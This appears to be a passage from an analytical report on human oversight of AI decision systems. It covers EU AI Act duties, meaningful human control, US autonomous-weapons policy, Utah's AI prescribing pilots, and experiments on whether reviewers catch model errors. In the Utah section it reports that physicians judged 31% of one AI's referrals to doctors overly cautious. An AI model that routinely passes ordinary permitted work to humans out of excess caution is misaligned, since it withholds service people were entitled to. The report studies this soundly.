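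Inside one organisation the link can be more direct. On the earlier figures, the benefits agency handles 800 claims a year with certificates from foreign doctors, and the model gets 120 of them wrong. Caseworkers who catch 40% of errors would reverse 48 of these, or four a month. Each of the forty caseworkers would reverse only about one a year, so nobody would see a pattern. But if caseworkers have to choose a reason for every override from a list, the analyst will receive four reports a month about the same kind of certificate. Her own monthly random sample of 400 claims would contain only about one such error. She can then have the model repaired and use the log to reopen the cases her colleagues missed.

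### How the two can get in each other's way

Kaminski expects individual rights and systemic regulation to be in tension at times. This could happen in the benefits agency even if nobody does a bad job. Suppose the analyst audits only final decisions, after the caseworkers have reviewed them, and a software update doubles the model's error rate from 3% to 6%. The caseworkers still correct 40% of the model's errors, so the error rate in final decisions rises only from 2.8% to 4.5%. The errors in her monthly sample rise from about 11 to about 18, whereas they would rise from about 12 to about 24 if she audited the model's recommendations. Caseworkers who correct more errors make the fault harder for her to detect. The agency can avoid this by logging the model's recommendation separately from the final decision and auditing both.

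Appeals can also hide a fault in the model. An agency that quietly restores the payment of everyone who complains will have few angry claimants and little reason to repair the model. Official approval can in turn weaken an individual's position. A claimant who thinks the model misjudged her has to argue against an approved product with a published error rate of 3%. A busy appeals officer could easily assume that she is among the other 97%, even though the error rate is not evidence about the certificate in her file.

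### A benefits model under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 combines individual review with system-level oversight. *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal* (Griesel and Matschak, 2025) traces the Act's oversight provision to the Commission's expert group, which treated human oversight as one safeguard among several.

Suppose the benefits agency is in an EU country and buys its model from a software company. The Act's high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke those benefits.

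Article 9 requires the company to run a risk management process for as long as the model is in use. The company must identify the foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. Ignored medical certificates would be one such risk. It must reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible, and test the model against measures it chose beforehand. Article 12 requires the model to record events automatically, so that people can later identify risks and follow how it operated.

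Much of Article 14, on human oversight, is about design. The company must supply a model that people can effectively oversee while it is in use. The agency's overseers must be able to understand the model's capacities and limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system safely. This oversight is meant particularly for risks that remain despite the Act's other requirements, including those on design and testing. The article does not require the agency to have a person approve every decision.

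To address automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the model, the company only has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it. A warning on the screen might satisfy that wording, but a caseworker can be aware of the tendency and still follow a wrong recommendation.

The Act's strictest rule on individual review covers remote biometric identification, such as cameras that recognise faces in a station, and doesn't apply to the benefits model. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national lawmakers can lift this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate. Authorities in these areas probably have the most use for such cameras.

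Article 26 requires the agency to follow the company's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The agency must also monitor the model, keep the logs under its control for at least six months, and tell claimants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. If the agency has reason to think the model presents a risk, it must suspend use and inform the company and the authorities.

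Article 27 requires a public body to assess a model's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The body must describe how and how often it will use the model, whom the model might harm, how human oversight will work, and what it will do if harm occurs. It must then notify the market surveillance authority of the results but doesn't need the authority's approval, so this requirement is weaker than the council vote Green wants.

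After the sale, Article 72 requires the company to collect and analyse data on the model's performance throughout its lifetime. Much of this data would have to come from the agency. Article 86 lets a claimant ask the agency for a clear and meaningful explanation of the model's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. She can ask only if the decision affects her significantly and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not entitle her to a new decision. For that she needs another law, such as national rules on appeals or the GDPR's provision on automated decisions.

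| Article | Who acts | What the duty concerns |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Company | The system |
| 12, logs | Company builds them, agency keeps those it controls | The system, though an entry can help to reconstruct one decision |
| 14, human oversight | Company designs for it, agency's staff carry it out | One output when staff override it, the system when they monitor or stop it |
| 26, deployer duties | Agency | Mostly the system; the notice to claimants concerns the individual |
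| 27, fundamental-rights assessment | Agency | The agency's use of the system |
| 72, post-market monitoring | Company, with data from the agency | The system |
| 86, explanation | Agency, at a claimant's request | One decision |

Most of these duties concern the system, and most of the Act falls outside its human oversight rule. The Act also provides some of the public accountability that Kaminski found lacking in the GDPR, since public bodies must enter a summary of their rights assessment in an EU database.

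### A later start

These rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed most of them. The National Law Review, a legal news site, reports that an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the benefits model, to 2 December 2027. For systems embedded in products, such as an AI component of a medical device, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies. A summary by the law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, says the delay covers most of the obligations in the Act's third chapter. Articles 72 and 86 are in a later chapter, so lawyers may disagree about whether the delay covers them.

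The Act also requires the Commission to write guidelines on the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 14. A July timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum (2026), a think tank, lists forthcoming guidelines on the paragraphs about risk and quality management for companies that already follow similar procedures under other EU laws, and guidance on post-market monitoring. None of these documents would specify how well the agency's caseworkers must perform.

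### Checklists and experiments

Effective oversight is hard to test for until somebody defines it. The company that sells the benefits model will assess its own compliance, because the Act doesn't require an outside body for this kind of system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a range of possible tests, from checklists to experiments.

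An auditor using a checklist might ask whether the agency has told its overseers about automation bias, whether it has trained them, and whether the system has a stop button. The answers are quick and easy to get, but an agency could pass every item even if its caseworkers catch none of the system's errors. It is also hard to know when the list is complete, because one can always add another item, such as the skills an overseer needs or the maximum length of her shift.

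In an experiment, overseers work with the system for a set period while researchers count how many bad outputs they notice and correctly override. Researchers can also compare designs, for example different ways of explaining a recommendation. Such experiments measure what the Act is supposed to achieve. However, they require specialists, and a result from a benefits office may not hold in a hospital. Langer and colleagues add that it is unclear how often to repeat the test, since software updates and staff changes could make the results out of date.

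Suppose the agency wants to know whether a new screen raises the share of errors that caseworkers catch from 40% to 50%. For an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual level of statistical significance, it needs about 390 wrong recommendations for each screen. At an error rate of 3%, finding that many would take about 13,000 claims for each screen, or thirteen years of work for one caseworker who handles 1,000 claims a year. Planting errors makes the test much shorter but less natural.

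Langer and colleagues suggest combining a checklist with an experiment, which an auditor orders if the checklist gives unclear results. This would miss the worst case, an agency with perfect paperwork and inattentive caseworkers, because that agency would clearly pass the checklist. It would be better to choose some agencies for experiments at random, or to test any agency whose caseworkers almost never override the model.

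Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation could justify whatever it had done as the best possible option. When they wrote in 2025, European and international standards bodies were still drafting standards that might solve part of this problem.

### Meaningful human control

The debate about autonomous weapons produced another way of combining people and systems. From about 2013, campaigners demanded "meaningful human control" over attacks, without agreeing on what the phrase required. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from a theory of moral responsibility in which a person controls an action if it comes from her own way of making decisions and that way responds to reasons.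 They extended this idea to arrangements of people, machines and institutions, and set two conditions.

One condition, called tracking, is that the system must respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts of the situation. The other, called tracing, is that at least one person involved in the system's design or use must understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

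Neither condition requires a person to sign off on each decision or to be able to stop the system. If the benefits model ignores a medical certificate and a caseworker approves the result unread, the agency fails to track a reason that it accepts as valid, even though a human was in the loop. If she notices the certificate, the agency does track that reason, because the condition applies to the people and the machine together. Tracing can fail even in a well-staffed organisation. The company's engineers may not know benefits law, the caseworkers may not understand the model, and the director who bought it may know neither. The necessary understanding is then spread across several people, and no single person has enough of it.

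The account is less helpful on whose reasons should count. A minister may want to cut spending while a claimant wants to keep her income, and a model could track the minister's reasons perfectly without tracking the claimant's. Somebody with authority over both has to decide between them, so the question returns to a legislature. It is also hard to say how well a system must track reasons for the control to be good enough.

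### Human judgment in US weapons policy

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, applies a similar idea without using the campaigners' phrase. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets without further intervention once an operator activates them. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but not that a person approve each attack. It also gives people at several stages a role in that judgment.

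Designers must build the weapon to complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to break off or ask for further instructions. Testers must try it under realistic conditions. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the forces field them. Commanders who authorise the use of a weapon must take care and follow the law of war, and operators need training as well as controls they can readily understand. Some defensive weapons don't need the senior approvals, including supervised systems that protect a base or a crewed ship from attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the approvals when the military need is urgent.

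Under this scheme, human judgment shapes an attack that nobody approves individually, because the commander chooses the place and time and the designers determine what the weapon does outside those limits. This helps much less with facts that emerge after activation. If a bus full of civilians drives into the area, their safety depends on whether the designers foresaw it or an operator is watching and can still intervene. The approvals also share a weakness with the American rules for civilian agencies, because the department that wants the weapon decides whether to allow it. The people who apply the scheme also have wide discretion over what "appropriate" means.

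### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a different combination, in which monitoring gradually replaces individual review. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has processed prescription renewals there. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) relaxes some of the state's medical practice rules for twelve months. Patients prove their identity and photograph their prescription label or bottle. The software then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illnesses, and applies clinical guidelines. It may not start new treatments, change existing ones or renew controlled substances, and it must pass complicated cases to a physician. The company logs every decision point and reports to the state each month, and the state can end the agreement at any time.

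These limits apply in all three phases, but the physician's role changes. In the first phase, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the second, the AI issues the renewal and a physician reviews it soon afterwards. In the third, physicians review only a random sample. The original plan was for physicians to review the first 250 patients' prescriptions in advance, and officials have since said that the system must also show consistent safety before it moves to the next phase.

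Utah officials said so in a letter to the state's medical licensing board, Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members had asked for an immediate suspension because they worried that the AI would authorise refills without enough clinical oversight. The officials refused because a licensed physician was still reviewing every refill decision. This was a fair answer in April, but it relied on a review that the pilot is designed to phase out.

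In the state's results for the first five months, reported in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9% they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The AI passed the remaining 28% of cases to physicians, who considered 31% of these referrals overly cautious. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted that nobody had reported a serious safety incident and that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months, so the physicians had not yet reduced their review.

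An agreement rate of 91% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians and judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. Physicians reviewing this way can spot a bad conclusion but will have trouble noticing a question the AI never asked. If they also tend to defer to the AI's recommendation, poor review will raise the agreement rate and so strengthen the case for ending review. The state has started an independent review, which could help if its physicians examine some patients from scratch.

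In October 2026 Utah announced three more pilots. One lets an app from Nolla Health prescribe acne creams and gels, with unusually precise rules for reducing review. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), a physician checks prescriptions for the first 100 patients before they are sent, and those for the next 400 each week after they are sent. After that, a physician checks at least 10% once a month. The app moves to the next stage only if physicians agree with at least 95% of its prescriptions and it catches every case in which the drug is unsuitable for the patient, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026).

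The second condition is less strict than it sounds. If ten of the first 100 patients have a medical condition that rules out the drug, an app that misses such conditions 10% of the time would still have a 35% chance of catching all ten. The state may reasonably accept that risk for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness and dryness. A pilot with more dangerous drugs would need many more patients in its first phase.

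Michelle Mello of Stanford, cited by TechTarget, warns that vendors may significantly change a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. A state could address this by sending the company back to the first phase after a major update.

### When each layer relies on the next

Adding a layer of oversight can weaken the others. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this point in 2004 about guards at nuclear sites, who may do less when they know that others are also on watch. Two independent caseworkers who each catch 40% of a model's errors catch 64% between them. If each relaxes because of the other and catches only 20%, together they catch 36%, which is less than one attentive caseworker would catch alone, and employing two costs more.

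Under the AI Act, the software company and the agency could easily each rely on the other to catch the model's errors. The company may write in its risk file that caseworkers will notice when the model ignores a certificate. The agency may write in its rights assessment that the company's tests found an error rate of only 3%, and may therefore give its caseworkers four minutes per claim. Once the model is running, the company may wait for the agency's data to reveal faults while the agency waits for the company to warn it of them. Both files could pass a checklist even if nobody has measured whether caseworkers notice the model's errors.

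Defenders of a combination can reply that this danger is greatest when two people do the same job, and that in a good scheme each layer does a different job. None of the caseworkers can see the monthly error rate, so the analyst can't leave it to them. The analyst's samples have only about a one-in-eight chance of including a particular claim, so a caseworker can't count on the analyst to check that claimant's certificate.

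The reply holds as long as somebody tests each layer separately. The agency can plant wrong recommendations among the caseworkers' files to see how many they catch, and it can simulate a fault to see whether the analyst's monitoring detects it. If the company's risk file relies on caseworkers to catch errors, the regulator can make the company state what share it expects them to catch and who measured that share. If the company expects 90% and the caseworkers catch 40% in the agency's test, the company would have to repair the model or the agency would have to stop using it.

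## Whether reviewers catch the errors that matter

A reviewer who catches half of a model's errors can still increase a benefits agency's total errors if she also reverses correct recommendations. Suppose that 30 of the model's 1,000 recommendations are wrong. She reverses 15 of them, but she also reverses 5% of the 970 correct ones, which adds about 49 errors. The agency ends up with about 64 errors instead of 30.

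Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that she reverses (her catch rate), and *f* the share of right ones that she reverses (her false-override rate). For each recommendation, she removes *c* × *e* errors on average and adds *f* × (1 − *e*). Review therefore reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*).

More than half of her overrides therefore have to be right, but in the example fewer than a quarter are. The agency's hypothetical caseworkers, who catch 40% of the errors and reverse 1% of the correct recommendations, narrowly meet this standard, with 480 right overrides a year and 388 wrong ones.

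As the model improves, the reviewer can afford fewer mistakes of her own.

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Highest tolerable false-override rate if she catches half the errors | The same if she catches all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 3% | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 0.3% | 0.15% | 0.3% |

The formula gives all errors equal weight. If all 1,000 recommendations were to stop a payment, the reviewer's 15 good overrides would protect people's incomes, and her bad ones would let about 49 people keep money they weren't entitled to. Review would then be worthwhile if wrongly stopping a payment did more than about 3.2 times as much harm as wrongly continuing one, and many people would say it does. The formula also leaves out the reviewer's salary and any value a hearing has to the claimant apart from its result.

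### People, machines and both together

Early experiments were discouraging. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, describes one that Green and Yiling Chen published in 2019, in which people who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted better than people who did not, but worse than the algorithm alone. Fussey and Murray reported in 2020 that police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

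*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (Hedges' *g*), but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

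The first figure is relevant to an agency considering giving its caseworkers a model. For an agency that already has a model and is deciding whether to add reviewers, the relevant comparison is with AI alone. Combining people and AI produced better results than either alone when people were better at the task (*g* = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

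Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a study that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. When people overrode the AI, they introduced four more errors per 100 reviews than they corrected. In classifying photographs of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. They corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 photographs (63%). This may be because people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. The results are a problem for policies that rely on reviewers, since organisations often adopt a model because it outperforms their staff.

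The pattern has held since generative AI arrived. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 of the 1,955 measurements allowed the second comparison. The researchers checked the agents' work on just 30 papers at each stage, and they excluded simple predictive models, so the result applies only indirectly to a benefits score.

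Reviewers can be useful even if they and the AI together don't outperform the better of the two alone. Gaube and colleagues call outperforming the better one "standard synergy" and distinguish it from two less demanding kinds, detecting errors and taking over when a system fails. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy could still prevent a rare disaster, and an average over hundreds of laboratory tasks would hardly show that benefit. The laboratory setting is also a limitation. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most empirical work on oversight uses artificial checking tasks and proxy measures.

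### Doctors who see a wrong answer

Medical experiments show more directly what happens when the machine is wrong. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists assigned mammograms to standard diagnostic categories with a suggested category for each. They believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had written them. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

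The last column of the table applies the reported rates to those 40 mammograms. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have made 12 errors.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Expected errors in 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 15.3 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 14.3 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 11.5 |

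Only the very experienced group passes the break-even test, and only because the researchers made 30% of the suggestions wrong. At these rates, it would reduce errors only if more than 28% of suggestions were wrong. A real product with that many errors would probably not stay on the market. Radiologists might also catch a smaller share of errors if errors were so rare that they stopped expecting them.

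Wrong AI advice can make reviewers less accurate than they would be without AI, as it did in a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, the advice led them to move their estimate across an important 25% threshold, which corrected a mistake 29 times and replaced a right answer with a wrong one 38 times. Time pressure didn't make switches to a wrong answer more frequent, but it appeared to make the resulting errors larger.

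Other trials are more favourable. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with their usual resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second. The trial did not show that doctors with AI diagnosed better than the AI alone.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial, run by the model's developers, in which pathologists gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one in 0.2% of observations. Whether that is reassuring depends on how often the model was wrong. If it was wrong in 10% of observations, one in 50 of its errors led a pathologist to give up a right answer, but if it was wrong in 1%, one in five did.

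### Obvious errors and subtle ones

Reviewers catch large errors more easily than small ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had planted errors among them. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off. Overriding every rating they disagreed with would have reduced the number of errors only if at least 19% of the ratings were wrong. Noticing an error didn't always lead to action, since the experts rarely revised their own ratings.

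The errors that remain after a model improves can be the hardest for people to see. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) tested untrained people on pairs of faces that an algorithm had wrongly matched. Stricter settings produced fewer false matches, but the remaining pairs were harder to tell apart. Even at the strictest setting, reviewers rejected about 80% of the false matches, a much better catch rate than the radiologists'.

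They probably rejected many true matches too. The study gives the reviewers' sensitivity, *d*′, as about 1. In the usual definition,

*d*′ = *z*(share of false matches rejected) − *z*(share of true matches rejected),

where *z* converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For 80%, *z* is 0.84, so *z* for the true matches must be about −0.16, which corresponds to 44%. At those rates, review would reduce the number of errors only if more than about a third of the algorithm's matches were false. Police might still want it, because arresting the wrong person is worse than losing a lead, and trained examiners would probably do better. But reviewers' success also varied between algorithms with similar error rates, so a police force can't assume that its officers will do as well after it changes supplier.

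### Recruiters and a biased recommendation

Some of the errors that matter most are discriminatory, and a reviewer may not recognise them as errors. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested this for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruiting 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023.

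The researchers had first asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes and to decide how much of a profitable loan to repay. These people became the job and loan applicants. Each professional chose between applicants in 12 pairs and earned more if a chosen applicant had added well or repaid generously. One group chose without AI. Another saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The researchers told the third group that relying on this AI could lead them to discriminate.

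The professionals followed the biased AI as readily as the fair one, though they followed neither very much. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They favoured women without AI, lost this preference with the fair AI, and discriminated against women and Italians with the biased AI.

The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone can't prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The experiment supports the first claim well. It supports the second less well, because the professionals probably reduced the effect of the biased AI, which alone would always have picked its own favourite. But they overrode the fair AI just as often. When a reviewer rejects good and bad advice at the same rate, review helps only if more than half of the advice is wrong.

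In follow-up interviews, participants put their employer's interests ahead of their own views on fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override the AI. The stakes were small, as participants earned about five euros on average. They also had no information about the applicants beyond what the biased AI had, so they couldn't check it against independent evidence.

### Allegheny County's faulty scores

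Hotline workers who used Allegheny County's child welfare tool did have independent evidence. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls when deciding which reports to investigate. When the score for a child's predicted risk of removal from home reached 18, the screen labelled the case a mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline to investigate. After the launch, the county discovered that a technical fault had fed the model wrong inputs, often zeros, so some of the displayed scores were wrong.

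*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores workers saw with the scores the model should have produced. Workers were good at recognising scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those with an understated score and about 30% of the rest. Cases that should have carried the mandatory label had about the same chance of investigation whatever the screen showed, even when the displayed risk of removal was more than 12 points too low. The results of the investigations gave some independent support to these choices. Among investigated cases in the 11 to 15 range, social workers accepted more than half of the understated ones for services, compared with 15% of the others.

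Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They overrode the label and did not investigate in 43% of cases labelled mandatory by mistake, but they did the same in 34% of all cases labelled mandatory.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer several reasons why the workers succeeded. The workers had heard the call, and they could look up the family's history in the county's records, which were correct even where the model had received zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool showed only a score, without the inputs or an explanation. Displaying the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded workers to stop consulting the records.

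This is the strongest evidence here that reviewers can catch serious errors, because trained staff were making real decisions about children and didn't know that anyone would study their response to a fault. But most of the scores on the screen were equal or very close to the correct ones, and the errors were often mild. A "wrong" score was one that differed from the model's own correct calculation, which may itself have been a poor estimate of the child's risk. Because the study was retrospective, the researchers couldn't test which of the workers' advantages helped them catch errors. The radiologists also had independent evidence, the mammogram, but it didn't protect most of them from wrong suggestions. One difference is that the radiologists saw a suggested answer to the exact question they had to decide, while the county's score was one consideration among several.

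### What an override rate can show

An organisation can easily report how often its reviewers override recommendations without knowing whether they were right to do so. Suppose two caseworkers each receive 1,000 recommendations, 30 of them wrong, and each overrides 30. One overrides all 30 wrong recommendations, leaving no errors. The other picks cases at random, catches about one error and creates 29 new ones, leaving 58. Both have an override rate of 3%. A rate close to zero is also ambiguous, since reviewers may be missing errors or the model may hardly ever be wrong.

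A high override rate is more informative than a low one. If a model makes 30 wrong recommendations, at most 30 overrides can be justified, so a caseworker who makes more than 60 must be wrong in most of them. Review adds more errors than it corrects whenever the override rate is more than twice the model's error rate.

In one trial cited in *Man and machine*, judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. Overriding the other 30% could have reduced errors only if at least 15% of all recommendations were wrong. But it is often unclear what counts as a wrong recommendation to a judge, because a judge may accept the tool's prediction and still depart from its recommendation because of a factor the tool leaves out.

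Knowing which cases reviewers override is more useful. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of bail in Kentucky in which judges overrode low and moderate risk assessments more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Another study they cite examined sentencing recommendations in Maryland that were wrong because of clerical mistakes. Judges tended to discount recommendations that were too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences. Like the hotline workers, they corrected errors in one direction better than in the other.

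Averages also hide good reviewers. *Man and machine* cites a 2025 study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Identifying these judges takes data on how their decisions turned out.

### Four conditions for an effective reviewer

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, offer a way to diagnose why a reviewer fails. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively only if she meets four conditions.

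A reviewer needs *causal power*, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A caseworker lacks it if the payment stops before her objection is processed. The reviewer also needs *epistemic access*, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. She needs *self-control*, the ability to decide on a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion or a monotonous job can prevent this. Finally, she needs *fitting intentions*, which means she wants to reduce the risk. An admissions officer who deliberately marks down applicants of colour may meet the other three conditions, but she makes the outcome worse.

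Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible. They allow for degrees of effectiveness and don't say how much is enough.

The conditions explain some of the contrasts in the evidence. The hotline workers had unusually good epistemic access because their records didn't depend on the model's inputs. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment could reject any recommendation and had been warned about the bias, so their failure had more to do with intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar conflict, in which a recruiter must prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. If she can correct an unfair shortlist only by inviting apparently weaker candidates, she can't do both well. Training her to recognise bias would not remove the conflict, but giving the fairness check to someone else might.

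### What has helped

Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation is a promising measure. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that making people think about a case for themselves leaves them less swayed by the machine's answer, although they also like the system less. The measure doesn't always work, since the pathology experts who abandoned 38 right answers had made their own estimates first. But it does leave a record of reviewers' initial judgments, which an agency can use to find out whether the advice helped.

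Training can also help if reviewers practise on the system's actual mistakes, because they learn what its errors look like. A lecture on automation bias is easier to organise but doesn't give them this practice. Earlier research found that training reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it.

Another approach gives people fewer decisions. In conformal prediction, the model produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system decides if the set contains a single answer, and a person chooses if there are several. Sterz and colleagues report that this restriction has made joint decisions more accurate in certain tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results in 2026 when people and AI did different parts of a task, although the comparison can't show that the division of labour caused the improvement.

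The evidence on explanations of AI advice conflicts. They made no significant difference in the 2024 meta-analysis, but in the 2026 one they were associated with larger gains over people working alone. People also improve when they accept more of a good model's advice, so those gains don't show that explanations help people catch errors. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the harm.

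Holding reviewers accountable for their decisions can also reduce automation bias, according to research cited by De-Arteaga and colleagues. Solove and Matsumi expect reviewers to feel pressure to agree with the model if they have to justify only their overrides. The agency could avoid this by asking for reasons in a random selection of cases, whether or not the caseworker followed the model.

### Losing practice

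The hotline workers had learned their job before the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as one of the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over part of a job, the operator's skills deteriorate, yet supervising the machine can be harder than doing the original job.

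Reviewers can miss errors because they have stopped paying attention or because they lack the skill to recognize them. A reviewer who has seen a reliable system succeed for months may check less because nothing bad happens when she skips a check, which psychologists call learned carelessness. A reminder or a planted error might restore her attention, but it would not give her a skill she has lost or never learned.

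For the invented caseworkers, a modest decline in the share of errors they catch would make review counterproductive. If the model is wrong in 3% of cases and the caseworkers wrongly override 1% of its correct decisions, review reduces errors only if they catch more than 32% of the model's errors. If their catch rate fell from 40% to 25%, review would go from removing a net 92 errors a year to adding a net 88.

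Most experiments are too short to detect such a decline, and Vaccaro and colleagues caution that their estimates don't establish how working with AI affects learning or whether people retain their skills. An agency could measure these effects by withholding the recommendation in a random 5% of claims. In the invented agency, each of the forty caseworkers would decide about 50 claims a year unaided. This would give them some practice, and comparing new and experienced staff on these claims would show whether the new ones had learned the job.

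### A trial for a single use

An agency can learn a good deal from overrides alone about whether its reviewers reduce errors. When a caseworker agrees with the model, the decision is the same as it would have been without her. The agency therefore only has to record each recommendation before she sees it and ask independent experts to decide the overridden claims again, without telling them which conclusion was the model's and which was hers. Review reduces errors if the caseworker was right in more than half of these claims.

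Having experts examine only the caseworkers' overrides takes much less work than comparing two large groups of claims, one with review and one without. Suppose that caseworkers reduce the error rate from 3% to 2.8% and that 55% of their overrides are right. To have an 80% chance of detecting the lower error rate, the agency would need about 83,000 claims in each group. If it examined only overrides, it would need about 700, or ten months' worth. The experts would need better evidence than the caseworkers had, which they could get by telephoning the claimant or her doctor, for example.

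Besides judging the overrides, the experts would have to examine a random sample of the claims in which caseworkers agreed with the model, to find errors the caseworkers missed. To learn whether it should have a model at all, the agency would also have to assign claims randomly to caseworkers who see a recommendation or to caseworkers who don't. If unaided caseworkers made errors in 5% of claims, about 1,200 claims in each group would be enough to detect the improvement, but the agency would need more if caseworkers differed widely.

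The trial has to use random assignment. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) compares recruitment with and without AI recommendations at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters could choose whether to look at the AI's list of candidates. The comparison covers real work, but recruiters may have looked at the list mainly for certain kinds of vacancy, which could explain some of the difference. The trial should also last long enough for caseworkers to get used to the model. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design such experiments.

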